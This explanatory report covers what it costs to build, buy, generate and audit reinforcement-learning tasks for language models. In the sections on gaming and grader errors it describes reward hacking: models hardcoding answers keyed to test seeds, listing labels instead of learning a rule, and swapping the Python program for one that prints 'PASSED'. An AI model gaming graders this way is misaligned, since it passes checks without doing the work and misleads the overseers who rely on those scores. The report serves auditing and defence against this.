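# What it costs to build and to audit reinforcement learning environments

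## The decision and the quantities it depends on

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. AI developers first applied it at scale to mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and have since extended it to spreadsheets, customer databases, finance and law. They now build large numbers of tasks or buy them, often from specialist vendors.

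A developer that owns a thousand such tasks and has a fixed sum left can buy another thousand, or pay people and models to look for faults in the ones it has. The case for buying is that training uses up tasks quickly. Benchmarks, the public task sets that researchers use to measure models, typically hold a few dozen to a few hundred tasks in which a model acts over many steps, which *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes as nowhere near enough for training. The case for checking is that some graders give full marks to work that does not do what the task asks. In interviews by Barber and Denain for the research organization Epoch AI, 18 people at vendors and AI developers consistently named resistance to this problem as the most important mark of quality.

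*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) describes a similar choice as a trade-off between quantity and quality, since building more tasks on a fixed budget means putting less effort into each and getting worse tasks on average. That choice arises when the tasks are being built. A developer that already owns its tasks has spent the money to build them and still has to decide whether they are worth the computing power needed to train on them.

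### How a model learns from graded tasks

A task consists of a prompt and a grader. The prompt gives the model a goal, such as fixing a named bug in a program. The grader, which can be a program, a test suite or a second model, scores each attempt, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A rollout is one complete attempt. In a rollout on a coding task, the model can read files, run commands and edit code before it submits its answer.

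The model makes several rollouts of the same task because the training method compares them. If two of eight rollouts pass, the average score is 0.25. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, subtracts that average from each rollout's score, which gives plus 0.75 for the two that passed and minus 0.25 for the six that failed. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores.) The software then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actions in the two passing rollouts a little more probable and those in the other six a little less. It repeats this procedure on other tasks. The calculation does not depend on why a rollout passed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

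If all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, each one's distance from the average is zero and the weights do not change, though the developer has still paid for the rollouts. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) adds that such groups become more frequent as training goes on, because the model gets closer to always passing the easy tasks while it still always fails the hardest. This is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

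So a task's value depends on which model trains on it and when. Tasks that the model always solves are worth nothing for training, however well built. A pass rate of zero may mean that the task is difficult, or that it is impossible because the prompt or the grader is faulty, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. One vendor's founder told Barber and Denain that a zero is acceptable only if another person has solved the task without seeing the answer.

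### Environments and tasks

The environment consists of the actions the model can take and the files, data and software that determine what those actions do. It might be a snapshot of a code repository, an imitation of Airbnb with realistic listings, or a copy of a spreadsheet program. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, relaying a report in The Atlantic, describes an elaborate one, a fictional pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep. The data company Turing invented Cirrus Sleep's financial records, performance reviews and office gossip.

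One environment can hold many tasks. According to Barber and Denain, a cloned application might support hundreds, while a coding environment often contains just one, because setting up a repository is relatively cheap. A published collection listed in Hugging Face's *Environments* falls in between, with 10,000 tasks across 1,000 environments. The meaning of "environment" also varies. In the documentation of NeMo Gym, a software library for this kind of training, an environment includes a whole dataset of tasks, whereas some people in the trade use the word for a single container with a single task.

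A price per environment can therefore be badly misleading, and the cost per task is a safer comparison. SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science* puts the price of a cloned website at about $20,000. That comes to $100 per task if the clone supports 200 tasks, but $2,000 if it supports ten. Prompts and graders cost extra if the seller did not include them.

The distinction also matters for checking, because some faults affect one task and others affect every task that shares the same grading code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised a benchmark of 731 coding tasks whose original grader ran in the sandbox the model had just used. A model could earn full marks without touching the code it was meant to fix, by running a script that replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Grading every submission in a fresh copy of the sandbox closed that route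 for all the tasks at once, whereas missing tests have to be added one task at a time.

### Gaming

Suppose the task is to write a program that converts Roman numerals into ordinary numbers, and the grader runs the program on IV, IX and XL and checks for 4, 9 and 40. A program that only stores those three answers passes, but it cannot convert XII. Earning the reward without doing the task is called gaming, or reward hacking in much of the literature. "Gaming" here describes the result and implies nothing about intention.

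Real cases look much like the toy one. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined code fixes from a public dataset that researchers had used to train a coding model. Every fix was in the dataset because it passed its tests, but one of them checked for the random-number seeds that the test used and returned answers from a built-in table. Gaming also occurs outside software. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes exercises in which a model should infer a general rule from labeled examples. Trained models often skip the rule and list each example's label, which is enough to pass a grader that checks only the labels.

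Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, tell from the training log (prompts, rollouts, scores and weights) whether the grader accepts wrong answers. They compare two worlds with the same prompts, grader and training method. In one, every answer the grader accepts is correct; in the other, some accepted answers are wrong. The log has the same statistical distribution in both, so no monitor that uses only the log can distinguish them, however much data it has. The proof assumes that the grader never rejects a correct answer and that the developer knows nothing about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts. The result does not apply to a developer who reads a sample of rollouts and knows what a right answer looks like, but that reading is already an audit. It provides information that more training with the same grader would not.

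### Accepting wrong work and rejecting correct work

Dan and colleagues define a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A grader can violate this definition by rejecting a solution that satisfies the instruction or by accepting one that doesn't.

A grader can accept wrong work, which statisticians call a false positive. In one task that Dan and colleagues discarded, the model had to add a cache to a program, but the tests covered only the cases where the cache reports an error, so a cache that never stored or returned anything passed. A task is hackable if a specified attacker can find at least one wrong solution that the grader accepts. The attacker has to be part of the definition because Rajan's measured rate on the same 49 coding tasks rose from 22.4% to 57.8% when a stronger model did the attacking.

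A grader can also reject correct work, which is called a false negative. The simplest case is a mathematics grader that compares text and rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". In another of Dan and colleagues' tasks, the instruction was to fall back on a folder's name, so two AI agents reported "Sample.app". The test required "Sample" because the reference solution (the known correct answer) strips the ".app" ending, a step the instruction didn't mention.

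The two errors affect training differently. If one rollout in the group of eight games the task and none solves it, the gamed rollout gets plus 0.875 and the honest failures get minus 0.125, so the update strongly favors gaming. If four honest solutions had also passed, the gamed rollout would have gotten only plus 0.375. Training therefore reinforces gaming most when honest success is rare, which is a reason to worry about hard tasks in particular. If instead two rollouts are correct and the grader rejects one over its formatting, the rejected solution gets minus 0.125, the same as the failures. Training then makes that solution slightly less likely, which is a milder loss. Across the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, the damage depended less on how often a grader erred than on whether the model could find and reproduce the error.

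The more common error depends on the type of grader. Gupta and Joshi found that graders which match a final answer against a key err mostly by rejecting correct work, while test suites and judging models tend to err by accepting wrong work, with exceptions in each group. An audit that is good at finding one error may miss the other. Of the 480 tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired or removed, 403 fell into categories that make correct solutions fail. Rajan then tried to get wrong solutions past the graders for 100 tasks sampled from the revised set, and succeeded with 23 of them.

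### The quantities to estimate

To divide its budget, the developer needs an estimate of each of the following.

- The cost of building a task. This includes the prompt, the grader, a reference solution and the task's share of the environment.
- The compute that the task will consume over its life, meaning all rollouts in every training run that uses it. Erdil and colleagues put this at about $2,400, which would be more than many tasks cost to buy. The developer pays it whether or not the grader is sound.
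- The flaw rate: what share of tasks are hackable, by a named attacker, and what share reject correct work.
- The cost of auditing a task, and the detection rate, which is the share of flawed tasks that the audit finds. False alarms add to the cost, because someone has to investigate them. Engineers working with Dan and colleagues examined 200 flagged tasks and concluded that on 45 of them the flag did not hold.
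- The cost of a repair and how often repairs succeed. A repair has to do two things. The attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts to game the grader that work, must fall, and the honest solve rate, the share of legitimate attempts that pass, must not fall with it. Some tasks are not worth repairing, and then the developer loses what it paid to build them.
- The value of a sound task, in improvement of the model on work that someone cares about. This shrinks with time. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* observes that vendors hurry to sell an environment to as many customers as they can before better models make it worthless.
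- The value that remains in a flawed task. A model may solve a hackable task honestly most of the time and learn from it.
- The harm that a flawed task does if the model learns to game it, on that task and possibly elsewhere.

These estimates depend on one another. A high flaw rate strengthens the case for an audit only if the audit finds the flaws and the repairs work. High compute costs favor auditing before training begins. If a gamed task only wastes its own compute, a developer with cheap tasks could reasonably tolerate many of them. But one gamed task that changes how the model behaves everywhere could cost more than the whole collection did.

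### Where the numbers come from

Much of what outsiders know about prices comes from interviews. Barber and Denain spoke with nine people and received written answers from nine more, at environment startups, newer AI companies and the leading developers. The interviews cover unpublished contracts, but the respondents are anonymous, and those who sell environments have a stake in what buyers consider a normal price.

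Vendors and investors also make public claims, and they have a clear financial interest in them. Erdil and colleagues work at Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, and they conclude that developers should spend far more on each task. Their calculation is open, so a reader who doubts an input can replace it. Other claims give the reader less detail to check. Inc. Russia reports the chief executive of Halluminate, a vendor of financial environments, as saying that environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful to the best models. A partner at the firm that led Halluminate's latest funding round also expects specialized environments to matter more. People who work for buyers can also have a stake in vendors. Bespoke Labs, another vendor, raised $40 million from venture firms and from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke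 Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

The best evidence on auditing comes from papers that report the hours or money spent on their own work. Dan and colleagues report 404 hours of labor by 23 contracted engineers. Rajan reports $14.36 in model fees for the execution checks on the SWE-bench tasks, excluding his own time. These records of completed work deserve more weight than a quoted price range. But most of Dan's co-authors work for Scale AI, which sells training data, and in Rajan's study of training data, models wrote the checks and judged the disputed cases, with no person labeling any of them. Both papers also deal with public tasks. The private collections that developers buy may be cleaner, because the buyer pays for quality control, or worse, because fewer people have looked at them.

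## Pricing a new task: vendor quotes, expert labor and automatic generation

A task from a vendor usually costs hundreds of dollars or more, while a language model can generate a coding task for a few cents. The vendor's price has to cover expert labor, review, management and profit, but the figure for a generated task often includes only the cost of running the model.

### What vendors charge

The best public evidence on price still comes from Barber and Denain's interviews from early 2026. Several interviewees, including the founder of an environment company, agreed on a range of $200 to $2,000 per task, and a researcher at a newer AI developer said this matched what they had seen. Especially complex software engineering tasks can reach $20,000, though the founder said this was rare.

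Environments are priced separately. SemiAnalysis put the price of a cloned website at $20,000 in January 2026, and also reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. Vendors hire overseas developers to copy the interface of a site such as DoorDash. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack. Cheap clones may be unusable. A researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that many clones are buggy sites thrown together with a language model, and that these are useless.

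Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a developer pays four to five times as much if the vendor agrees not to sell the same work to anyone else. Exclusivity doesn't improve the grader, but the higher price is roughly what one would expect if a vendor can normally sell to four or five customers and wants compensation for losing the others.

It also makes the $200 to $2,000 range harder to interpret, because Barber and Denain don't say whether those prices are for exclusive sales. If they aren't, the exclusive equivalent is $800 to $10,000. But SemiAnalysis reports that most environment companies sell under exclusive contracts, so the range may already include the premium.

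Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter, and one researcher had seen deals of $300,000 to $500,000. At $1,000 per task, a deal of that size buys 300 to 500 tasks if none of the money is spent on the environments themselves.

Erdil and colleagues, who sell tasks, argued in 2025 that spending much less than $500 per task was already inefficient, and that this figure would rise about fivefold within a year. They derived the figure from the cost of compute to estimate what developers should pay, so it shouldn't count as a second observation of the market price.

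Sources from later in 2026 are less helpful. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, reports the revenue of the financial-environment vendor Halluminate in October but no price per task. Scale AI's sales catalogue, *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, offers ready-made environments for license without listing prices. The early-2026 range is therefore the one to use, though prices may have changed since.

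### Building a price from labor

One can check whether the quoted range is plausible by adding up the work. According to SemiAnalysis, software engineers build the environment, while people from the relevant profession design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what should earn a reward. Firms such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake recruit these professionals, typically for at least a quarter. Contrary Research puts Mercor's network at more than 30,000 experts, in fields including medicine, law and investment banking. Each candidate has a 20-minute video interview with an AI system.

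A simple formula for the price is

price = hours × hourly pay × (1 + overhead) ÷ (1 − margin)

where the hours include review, overhead is the cost of recruiting and managing people as a share of their pay, and margin is the share of the price that the vendor keeps as profit. Suppose that pay is $100 an hour, overhead is 25% and margin is 30%. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, and pay in particular will differ between, say, a junior programmer and a surgeon. A task that takes six hours to write and two to review then costs $800 in pay, $1,000 with overhead and about $1,430 at the vendor's price.

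The formula is more informative when used to convert a price into hours of work. On the same assumptions, $200 pays for a little over one hour, $2,000 for about 11 hours, and $20,000 for 112 hours, or nearly three working weeks. If the expert earns $200 an hour, the hours halve.

There is little published evidence on how long a task takes to write. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which describes an automatic generator, puts manual construction at "hours per task" without measuring it. *CLI-Gym* (2026) notes that Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, needed 93 contributors for 229 tasks. That is about two and a half tasks per person, but it doesn't show how many hours each task took.

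The time a task takes to complete gives a rough lower bound on its cost, because someone usually has to produce a reference solution. SemiAnalysis says the tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI test set of professional work, take a person several hours. An expert who writes such a task from scratch needs those hours for the solution, and more for the prompt, the supporting files and the grader. In one of Halluminate's benchmark tasks, according to Shao, a model has to revise a contract using a folder of 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The deal terms change along the way, so the author also has to make sure the documents support only one correct answer. A price of $200 could not cover that work unless the vendor sold the task several times or had a model write most of the documents.

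Overhead is the least certain input. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A researcher worried about contractors who hand in a language model's output. If managing the work costs as much as doing it, the estimate for the eight-hour task rises from $1,430 to about $2,290. Rejected work would add to this. If the vendor pays for three finished tasks and its reviewers accept two, the labor cost per accepted task rises by half.

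A vendor's price can also be lower than its costs. SemiAnalysis thinks Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies partly to drive prices down, and observes that a lively market attracts investors who subsidize the vendors. Large firms can also price environments aggressively because they earn money on recruiting and other data work, according to Sacra's *Labor and Distribution Edge over Fleet*. A developer that plans to buy for several years shouldn't assume that such prices will last.

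Some developers avoid the vendor's margin by hiring their own people. OpenAI is building an in-house data team, according to SemiAnalysis, and xAI has recruited its own tutors since it launched. In the example above, hiring directly would cut the cost of the eight-hour task from $1,430 to $1,000 if the developer manages the experts as cheaply as the vendor did.

### Turning existing code into tasks

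For coding, developers can skip much of this labor, because public repositories already contain problems, solutions and tests. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) started with about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from more than 30,000 repositories. It kept about 153,400 candidates, each of which resolved a reported issue, had been accepted into the main version of the program, changed between 1 and 15 files, and added or modified tests.

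The harder step was getting old software to run. A language model read each project's setup files and wrote up to three sets of installation instructions, then revised them if they failed. In 31% of the repositories, this produced a working installation for at least one task. Finally, the pipeline ran the tests with and without the original programmer's fix. At least one test had to fail without the fix, every failing test had to pass with it, and every test that had already passed had to keep passing. The 21,336 tasks that met these conditions came from just under 5% of the pull requests.

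The fix then serves as the reference solution and the tests as the grader. Running the tests on the fix shows that the grader accepts it, but not that the grader rejects wrong fixes or accepts other correct ones. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a task's tests were sound, using human judgments from an earlier benchmark. It was right on 67% of 413 examples, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer, so its labels are not a substitute for an audit.

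The successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), covers 20 programming languages and gives a better idea of the resources involved. Its 32,079 tasks took about 535,000 model calls to install the software and 583,809 container builds to validate the tasks. The builds took about 26,400 hours of machine time. That is about 17 model calls and 49 minutes of machine time per finished task. At a guessed price of 2 cents per call and 20 cents per hour of machine time, the two steps cost about 50 cents per task. If both guesses are ten times too low, they cost about $5.

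Mining works only where programmers have already made suitable changes. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by adding bugs to working programs. An AI agent installs the current version of a repository, a person checks the installation, and the software then creates bugs in several ways. It can have a model insert an error into a function, undo a past improvement, or rewrite a function from its description alone, which often introduces bugs even though the prompt doesn't request them. It can also alter code mechanically, for instance by deleting a loop, or combine several bugs into one. The pipeline keeps a bug only if it makes at least one previously passing test fail. A model then writes the bug report that serves as the prompt.

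Yang and colleagues spent $1,360 on 50,137 tasks, or 2.7 cents each, but that total pays for bug reports on only about 10,000 of the bugs. At their average of 2.54 cents per report, covering all the tasks would bring the model bill to about $2,430. One author also spent about 20 hours on the work, which would cost about $2,000 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. With this labor included, the full cost is about 9 cents per task.

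A cheap method of creating bugs can also produce worse training data than a free one. A small model was trained on successful solutions to each kind of bug, then tested on a standard benchmark. Bugs that a model had inserted on request, at less than a cent each, gave the worst result, with 5.7% of the benchmark solved. Mechanical alteration, which needs no model, gave 8.6%, and undoing past improvements gave 9.2%. The gap between those last two is well within the margin of error.

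### Generating tasks where there is nothing to mine

Command-line work has no equivalent of the pull request, which comes with a problem, a fix and tests. *SETA* (Shen, Huang et al., 2026) therefore starts from sources such as Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers. One model turns a question into a specification, and another writes the environment, prompt, reference solution and tests. Every test must fail before any work is done and pass after the reference solution runs. *SETA* used Claude Opus 4.6 to make 4,567 tasks this way, including variants of earlier tasks. It doesn't give a cost per task, but several similar projects do.

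*Terminal-World* (2026) also generates command-line tasks. *ClawEnvKit* builds environments for general-purpose agents from plain-language descriptions, and *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) builds imitation apps. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark rather than a training collection, tests whether simulated agents can reason about what others know.

| Source | Output | Reported spending | Cost per task or environment |
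|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 50,137 tasks | $1,360, plus about 20 hours of labor | 2.7 cents, or about 9 cents with labor and all bug reports |
| *ClawEnvKit* | 1,040 environments | $80 | 8 cents |
| *Terminal-World* | 5,723 environments | $578, excluding recorded solutions | 10 cents |
| *GUI-GENESIS* | 1,118 environments | $302 | 27 cents |
| *EnactToM* | Benchmark tasks | Reported per task | 74 cents per attempt, $9.70 per accepted task |

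Other projects count tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers bill for. The dollar figures here assume a price of $5 per million tokens. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) compares ways of creating a coding task, which range from about 4,500 tokens (about 2 cents) for asking a model to insert a bug to 2.29 million (about $11) for a method called FeatAdd. *CLI-Gym* used 2.3 billion tokens to create 1,655 command-line tasks, or 1.4 million (about $7) each. All of these costs are far below the vendors' range.

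### Why a ten-cent task can cost more than ten cents

*EnactToM*'s two figures differ by a factor of 13 because the pipeline made about 13 attempts for every task that passed its checks. A project with weaker checks will look cheaper. *GUI-GENESIS*, for instance, found that 82.65% of its environments passed their own verification, but it kept the failures too. Discarding them would have raised the cost per environment only from 27 to 33 cents. That increase matters much less to a developer than the roughly 190 unverified environments left in the collection.

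The cost per task also depends on which steps are counted. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports about 4,000 tokens per candidate task, but this covers only building the 100 environments that 51,566 candidates share. It excludes writing the individual tasks and deciding which to accept.

Most of these figures also leave out the cost of the labor to build the pipeline. Assuming an engineer spends three months on it at a total cost of $100,000, labor adds $2 per task if the pipeline produces 50,000 tasks and $20 if it produces 5,000, which is enough to make model costs a minor part of the total.

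Checks that catch subtler faults also cost more, because a model has to attempt the task. In one example from Shen and colleagues, the prompt asked for a report with a count of successful archives, but the tests required the exact label "archived_successfully", which was not in the prompt. GPT-5.4 failed all five attempts. The reference solution had passed because the same model wrote both it and the tests. That model consistently missed the problem when asked to review its own prompt. A separate model caught it by reading the failed attempts, and Shen and colleagues discarded 94 tasks using this method. However, they reviewed only tasks that every attempt had failed, so they could not find graders that accept wrong work.

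Finally, many generated tasks may be too easy for the buyer's model. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes generating tasks with SWE-smith and then removing the simplest, judged by the number of changed lines and files. If tasks cost ten cents each to generate and only one in a hundred is hard enough for a leading model, each usable task costs $10, plus the cost of the attempts needed to identify it.

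Even with all this, generated coding tasks cost less than $2,000 each. The higher price seems justified for work that has no public record, such as a private-equity deal, or for difficulty that current generators can't reliably produce. Where a public record does exist, developers generate tasks in large numbers. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 coding environments in nine programming languages, and according to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. The developer behind *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combined tasks from its own pipeline with tasks from vendors and seven public collections, then had models check them all against the same criteria. It used three separate model calls for each criterion and rejected any task that received at least one negative verdict.

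### Sharing the cost of an environment

Adding the cost of writing each task to its share of a $20,000 cloned website gives the following.

| Cost of writing each task | 10 tasks share the site | 300 tasks share the site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents (generated) | $2,000 | $67 |
| $200 | $2,200 | $267 |
| $2,000 (expert) | $4,000 | $2,067 |

With ten tasks, the site accounts for at least half of the cost in every row, so negotiating a lower price per task saves little. With 300 tasks, writing them soon becomes the larger cost. The two costs are equal when the number of tasks equals the site's price divided by the cost of one task. At $1,000 per task, that is 20 tasks for a $20,000 site and 300 for a $300,000 copy of Slack.

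A buyer has to spend more in total to get the lower average cost per task. Ten expert tasks on the site cost $40,000, and 300 cost $620,000. The lower average is also a saving only if the 300th task is as useful as the tenth, which is doubtful if all the tasks involve finding a listing on the same page. The buyer also has to ask whether a quoted price per task already includes the environment, because otherwise they may count the cost of the site twice.

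Sharing one software image among all the tasks from a repository also saves storage. Yang and colleagues do this, and their collection takes up 295 gigabytes. They estimate that a separate image for each task would have needed 50 to 150 terabytes.

### Why the market totals disagree

The best-known figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year (cited by Barber and Denain). Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (January 2026) estimates that Anthropic was spending "on the order of tens of millions annually" and expects this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would come to only $450 million, less than half of the figure The Information reported.

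Much of the gap probably arises because the $1 billion is what Anthropic discussed spending, while Wing estimated spending under contracts signed in 2025. Wing's estimate also covers only vendors of coding and computer-use environments, so it leaves out fields such as finance and anything Anthropic builds itself. It is unclear what the $1 billion was meant to include. Neither figure comes from published accounts, and Wing has a stake in the market, since Dina reports that it later invested in the environment vendor Bespoke Labs.

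Halluminate's revenue suggests that Wing's starting figure is too low for late 2026. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that the company's annualized revenue had passed the "mid-eight figures", or around $50 million, and that four of the five leading closed-source American developers were paying customers. If those four account for most of that revenue, each pays on average more than $10 million a year to a nine-person company that works only on finance. But the revenue figure comes from Wu, and it is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

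Larger vendors' revenue is a poor measure of spending on environments. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue reached $1 billion by February 2026, against $60 million for the environment company Fleet in April, but Mercor also earns money from recruiting and other data work. Scale AI, another vendor, has reported shares of its work rather than its revenue, and those shares depend on what is counted. One of its product heads told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning. Shao cites a company statement from the same month that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement learning environments.

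The totals are little help in pricing a task. At $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million tasks and $50 million would buy 50,000, but there is no public count of any American developer's tasks to show which number is closer.

### How quickly a task loses its value

Wu estimates that environments must double in complexity every six to eight months. If the cost of building a task rises in proportion to its complexity, replacing a $1,000 task a year later would cost between $2,800 and $4,000. The cost may well rise more slowly, because by complexity Wu means longer sequences of actions, harder reasoning and more files, and models can write some of those files. Wu also has a financial interest in the estimate, since he sells the replacements. Still, Wing VC, whose portfolio gives it a similar interest, agrees that one-off environments quickly stop being useful.

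An environment can stay useful longer than the tasks written for it. SemiAnalysis describes cloned websites as one-time purchases that developers reuse for later models. A copy of Slack can support harder tasks next year, so it makes sense to spread its price over several generations of tasks. Developers may have to recover the cost of an expert-written task in one or two training runs.

Delivery time is part of a task's price because the task is useful for a limited time. Scale AI advertises delivery of its ready-made data "within weeks rather than quarters". Suppose a $1,000 task would be useful for eight months from the day the developer orders it. Each month of use costs $125 if the task arrives at once, but $200 if it arrives after three months. Time spent auditing the task before it enters training raises the monthly cost in the same way.

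A task that is too easy for one model may still suit a weaker one. Shen and colleagues' collection contains useful tasks for models as different as the small Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4. They also used a model to make easy tasks harder by adding steps, edge cases and constraints. Across 143 pairs of original and revised tasks, the median share of tests that Qwen3-8B passed fell from 83% to 69%, and only 60% of the revised tasks were harder than the originals. Making tasks easier worked better, succeeding in 77% of 505 pairs, but a developer whose model is improving fast mostly needs harder tasks.

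## Estimating the compute a task will consume

A developer pays for a task once, but pays for computing power every time a model attempts it. Over the task's life, this comes to

lifetime compute = tokens per rollout × price per token × group size × number of uses

A task is used once each time a training run makes a full group of rollouts of it. A run that goes through its tasks twice uses each one twice, and a later run on the same tasks adds more uses.

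### Mechanize's estimate

Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize published the best-known estimate in August 2025. They priced computing power at the $15 per million output tokens that customers paid to use the model Grok 4. They reasoned that a developer who uses computing power for training gives up the revenue from selling it to customers at that price. They assumed a rollout of 500,000 tokens, which is five times the length they considered typical of leading developers' tasks, because Epoch AI had found that transcripts were growing about fivefold per year.

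At $15 per million tokens, a rollout of 500,000 tokens costs $7.50. With 64 rollouts per group, using a task once costs $480. Erdil and colleagues assumed each task would be used five times across research and production runs, for a total of $2,400.

With 100,000 tokens, a rollout costs $1.50, a group costs $96 and using the task five times costs $480. That is close to the $500 that Mechanize considered the least a developer should pay for a task in 2025. The larger figure was a forecast for about a year later. Barber and Denain repeat it as an estimate of what developers spend, but they take it from Mechanize, so it isn't independent support.

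One input, the group size of 64, seems to be wrong. Erdil and colleagues say it comes from the training of DeepSeek-R1, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 16 outputs per question. With groups of 16, the $2,400 falls to $600 and the $480 to $120.

The DeepSeek paper also allows a cost estimate based on hardware instead of customer prices. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of the model, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, or 332,800 groups in total. This took 512 GPUs about 198 hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost about $203,000, or 61 cents per group. The model went through its questions 1.6 times on average, so each question consumed about $1 of compute. Each attempt at a question was a single response, without the long series of actions in an agent's rollout. DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 for the rest.

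### The argument for expensive tasks

Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complements, so adding to or improving either one makes the other more valuable. A developer that trains on poor tasks wastes compute.

Suppose a developer pays $100 for a task and then spends $2,400 on training with it. Paying $200 instead for a better task would raise the total by 4%, so it is worthwhile if the model learns at least 4% more. If the compute costs only $10, the same upgrade raises the total by 91%. The argument for buying better tasks is therefore stronger when compute per task is high. It also depends on more expensive tasks being better, and Mechanize, which sells hand-built tasks, has an interest in buyers believing that.

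Erdil and colleagues predict that spending on each task will rise in proportion to the compute used on it. This doesn't follow from the complementarity of task quality and compute alone. Better tasks become more worthwhile as compute per task grows, but how much a developer should spend on them depends on how soon extra money stops improving them.

They forecast that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models by about August 2026. The latest public prices, from early 2026, were mostly $200 to $2,000 per task. The top of that range is close to the forecast, but these prices are from about half a year before the forecast date, so they can't show whether it was right.

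Mechanize's own staff have since described the market differently. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a 2026 discussion between Niederman, Yang and Erdil, Yang said developers need so many training environments that they end up wanting cheaper ones in very large quantities. He said they pay more per item for evaluations, the tests researchers use to compare versions of a model.

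### What critics said about the estimate

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a lower estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), before he had seen Mechanize's estimate. He guessed that a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1 and that a hard coding task might need 100 to 1,000 rollouts, for a total of $10 to $1,000.

A commenter, jsd, then pointed Greenblatt to the Mechanize post. jsd noted that 64 rollouts in each of five uses make 320 rollouts, which is within Greenblatt's range, so the two estimates differ mainly in the cost of each rollout. jsd also thought that 500,000 tokens was not especially high for hard coding tasks, which often use millions.

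Greenblatt replied that developers also train on many smaller tasks, so the average rollout would be shorter. He added that customer prices exceed the cost of compute, which "can easily add a factor of 3". He agreed with the direction of Mechanize's argument, but thought its forecast of spending on the average environment was too high by a factor of ten or more. He thought the overestimate was much smaller for the hardest coding tasks.

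Dividing the price by three lowers Mechanize's figure from $2,400 to $800. But the customer price covers only generating text, and a training run also has to update the model's weights. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs at Amazon, most of which used eight GPUs for generating text and eight for updating the model. If updating costs as much as generating, the true cost is two-thirds of the customer price, and Mechanize's figure falls only to $1,600. If a developer is turning away customers because it lacks hardware, the customer price is the right one to use, as Erdil and colleagues argue.

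Greenblatt also expected spending on environments to stay at around a tenth of spending on training compute. Developers already have an industrial process for buying more compute, but they can't easily build more environments quickly without wasting money. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research and development compute in 2026. The ratio is about 5%, roughly consistent with Greenblatt's guess. But the figures come from different companies, and the $19 billion pays for much besides reinforcement learning.

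If compute costs $10 to $1,000 per task and environments cost a tenth of that, the average task costs $1 to $100, which is less than vendors charge. The average can be lower than vendors' prices if developers generate most of their tasks. For example, one $1,000 task from a vendor and nine generated tasks at $1 each cost about $101 on average.

A reader of Redwood Research's blog made the opposite objection, suggesting that Greenblatt's estimate was 10 to 100 times too low. The reader guessed that a training run has around 100 steps with 100 rollouts each, or 10,000 rollouts. But a run spreads its rollouts over many tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model for 108 steps, each with 16 tasks and eight rollouts per task. The run had about 13,800 rollouts spread over 1,700 tasks, so each task received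 only about eight.

### How many rollouts a task receives

In the 2026 discussion, Erdil said a typical run uses a task "maybe a couple of times". If a developer repeats tasks too often, the model doesn't get the variety it needs to generalize. He concluded that the compute spent on any one task is "kind of small". With two uses instead of five, Mechanize's original estimate would fall from $2,400 to $960, and further to $240 with groups of 16.

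The comparison isn't exact, because in 2026 Erdil was describing a single run, whereas the five uses in 2025 covered several runs. A task that appears twice in each of three runs, for example, is used six times. Still, "kind of small" is hard to reconcile with a figure that exceeds the price of most tasks. Erdil now applies the argument about tires to evaluations, since a developer runs the same evaluation on hundreds of versions of its model.

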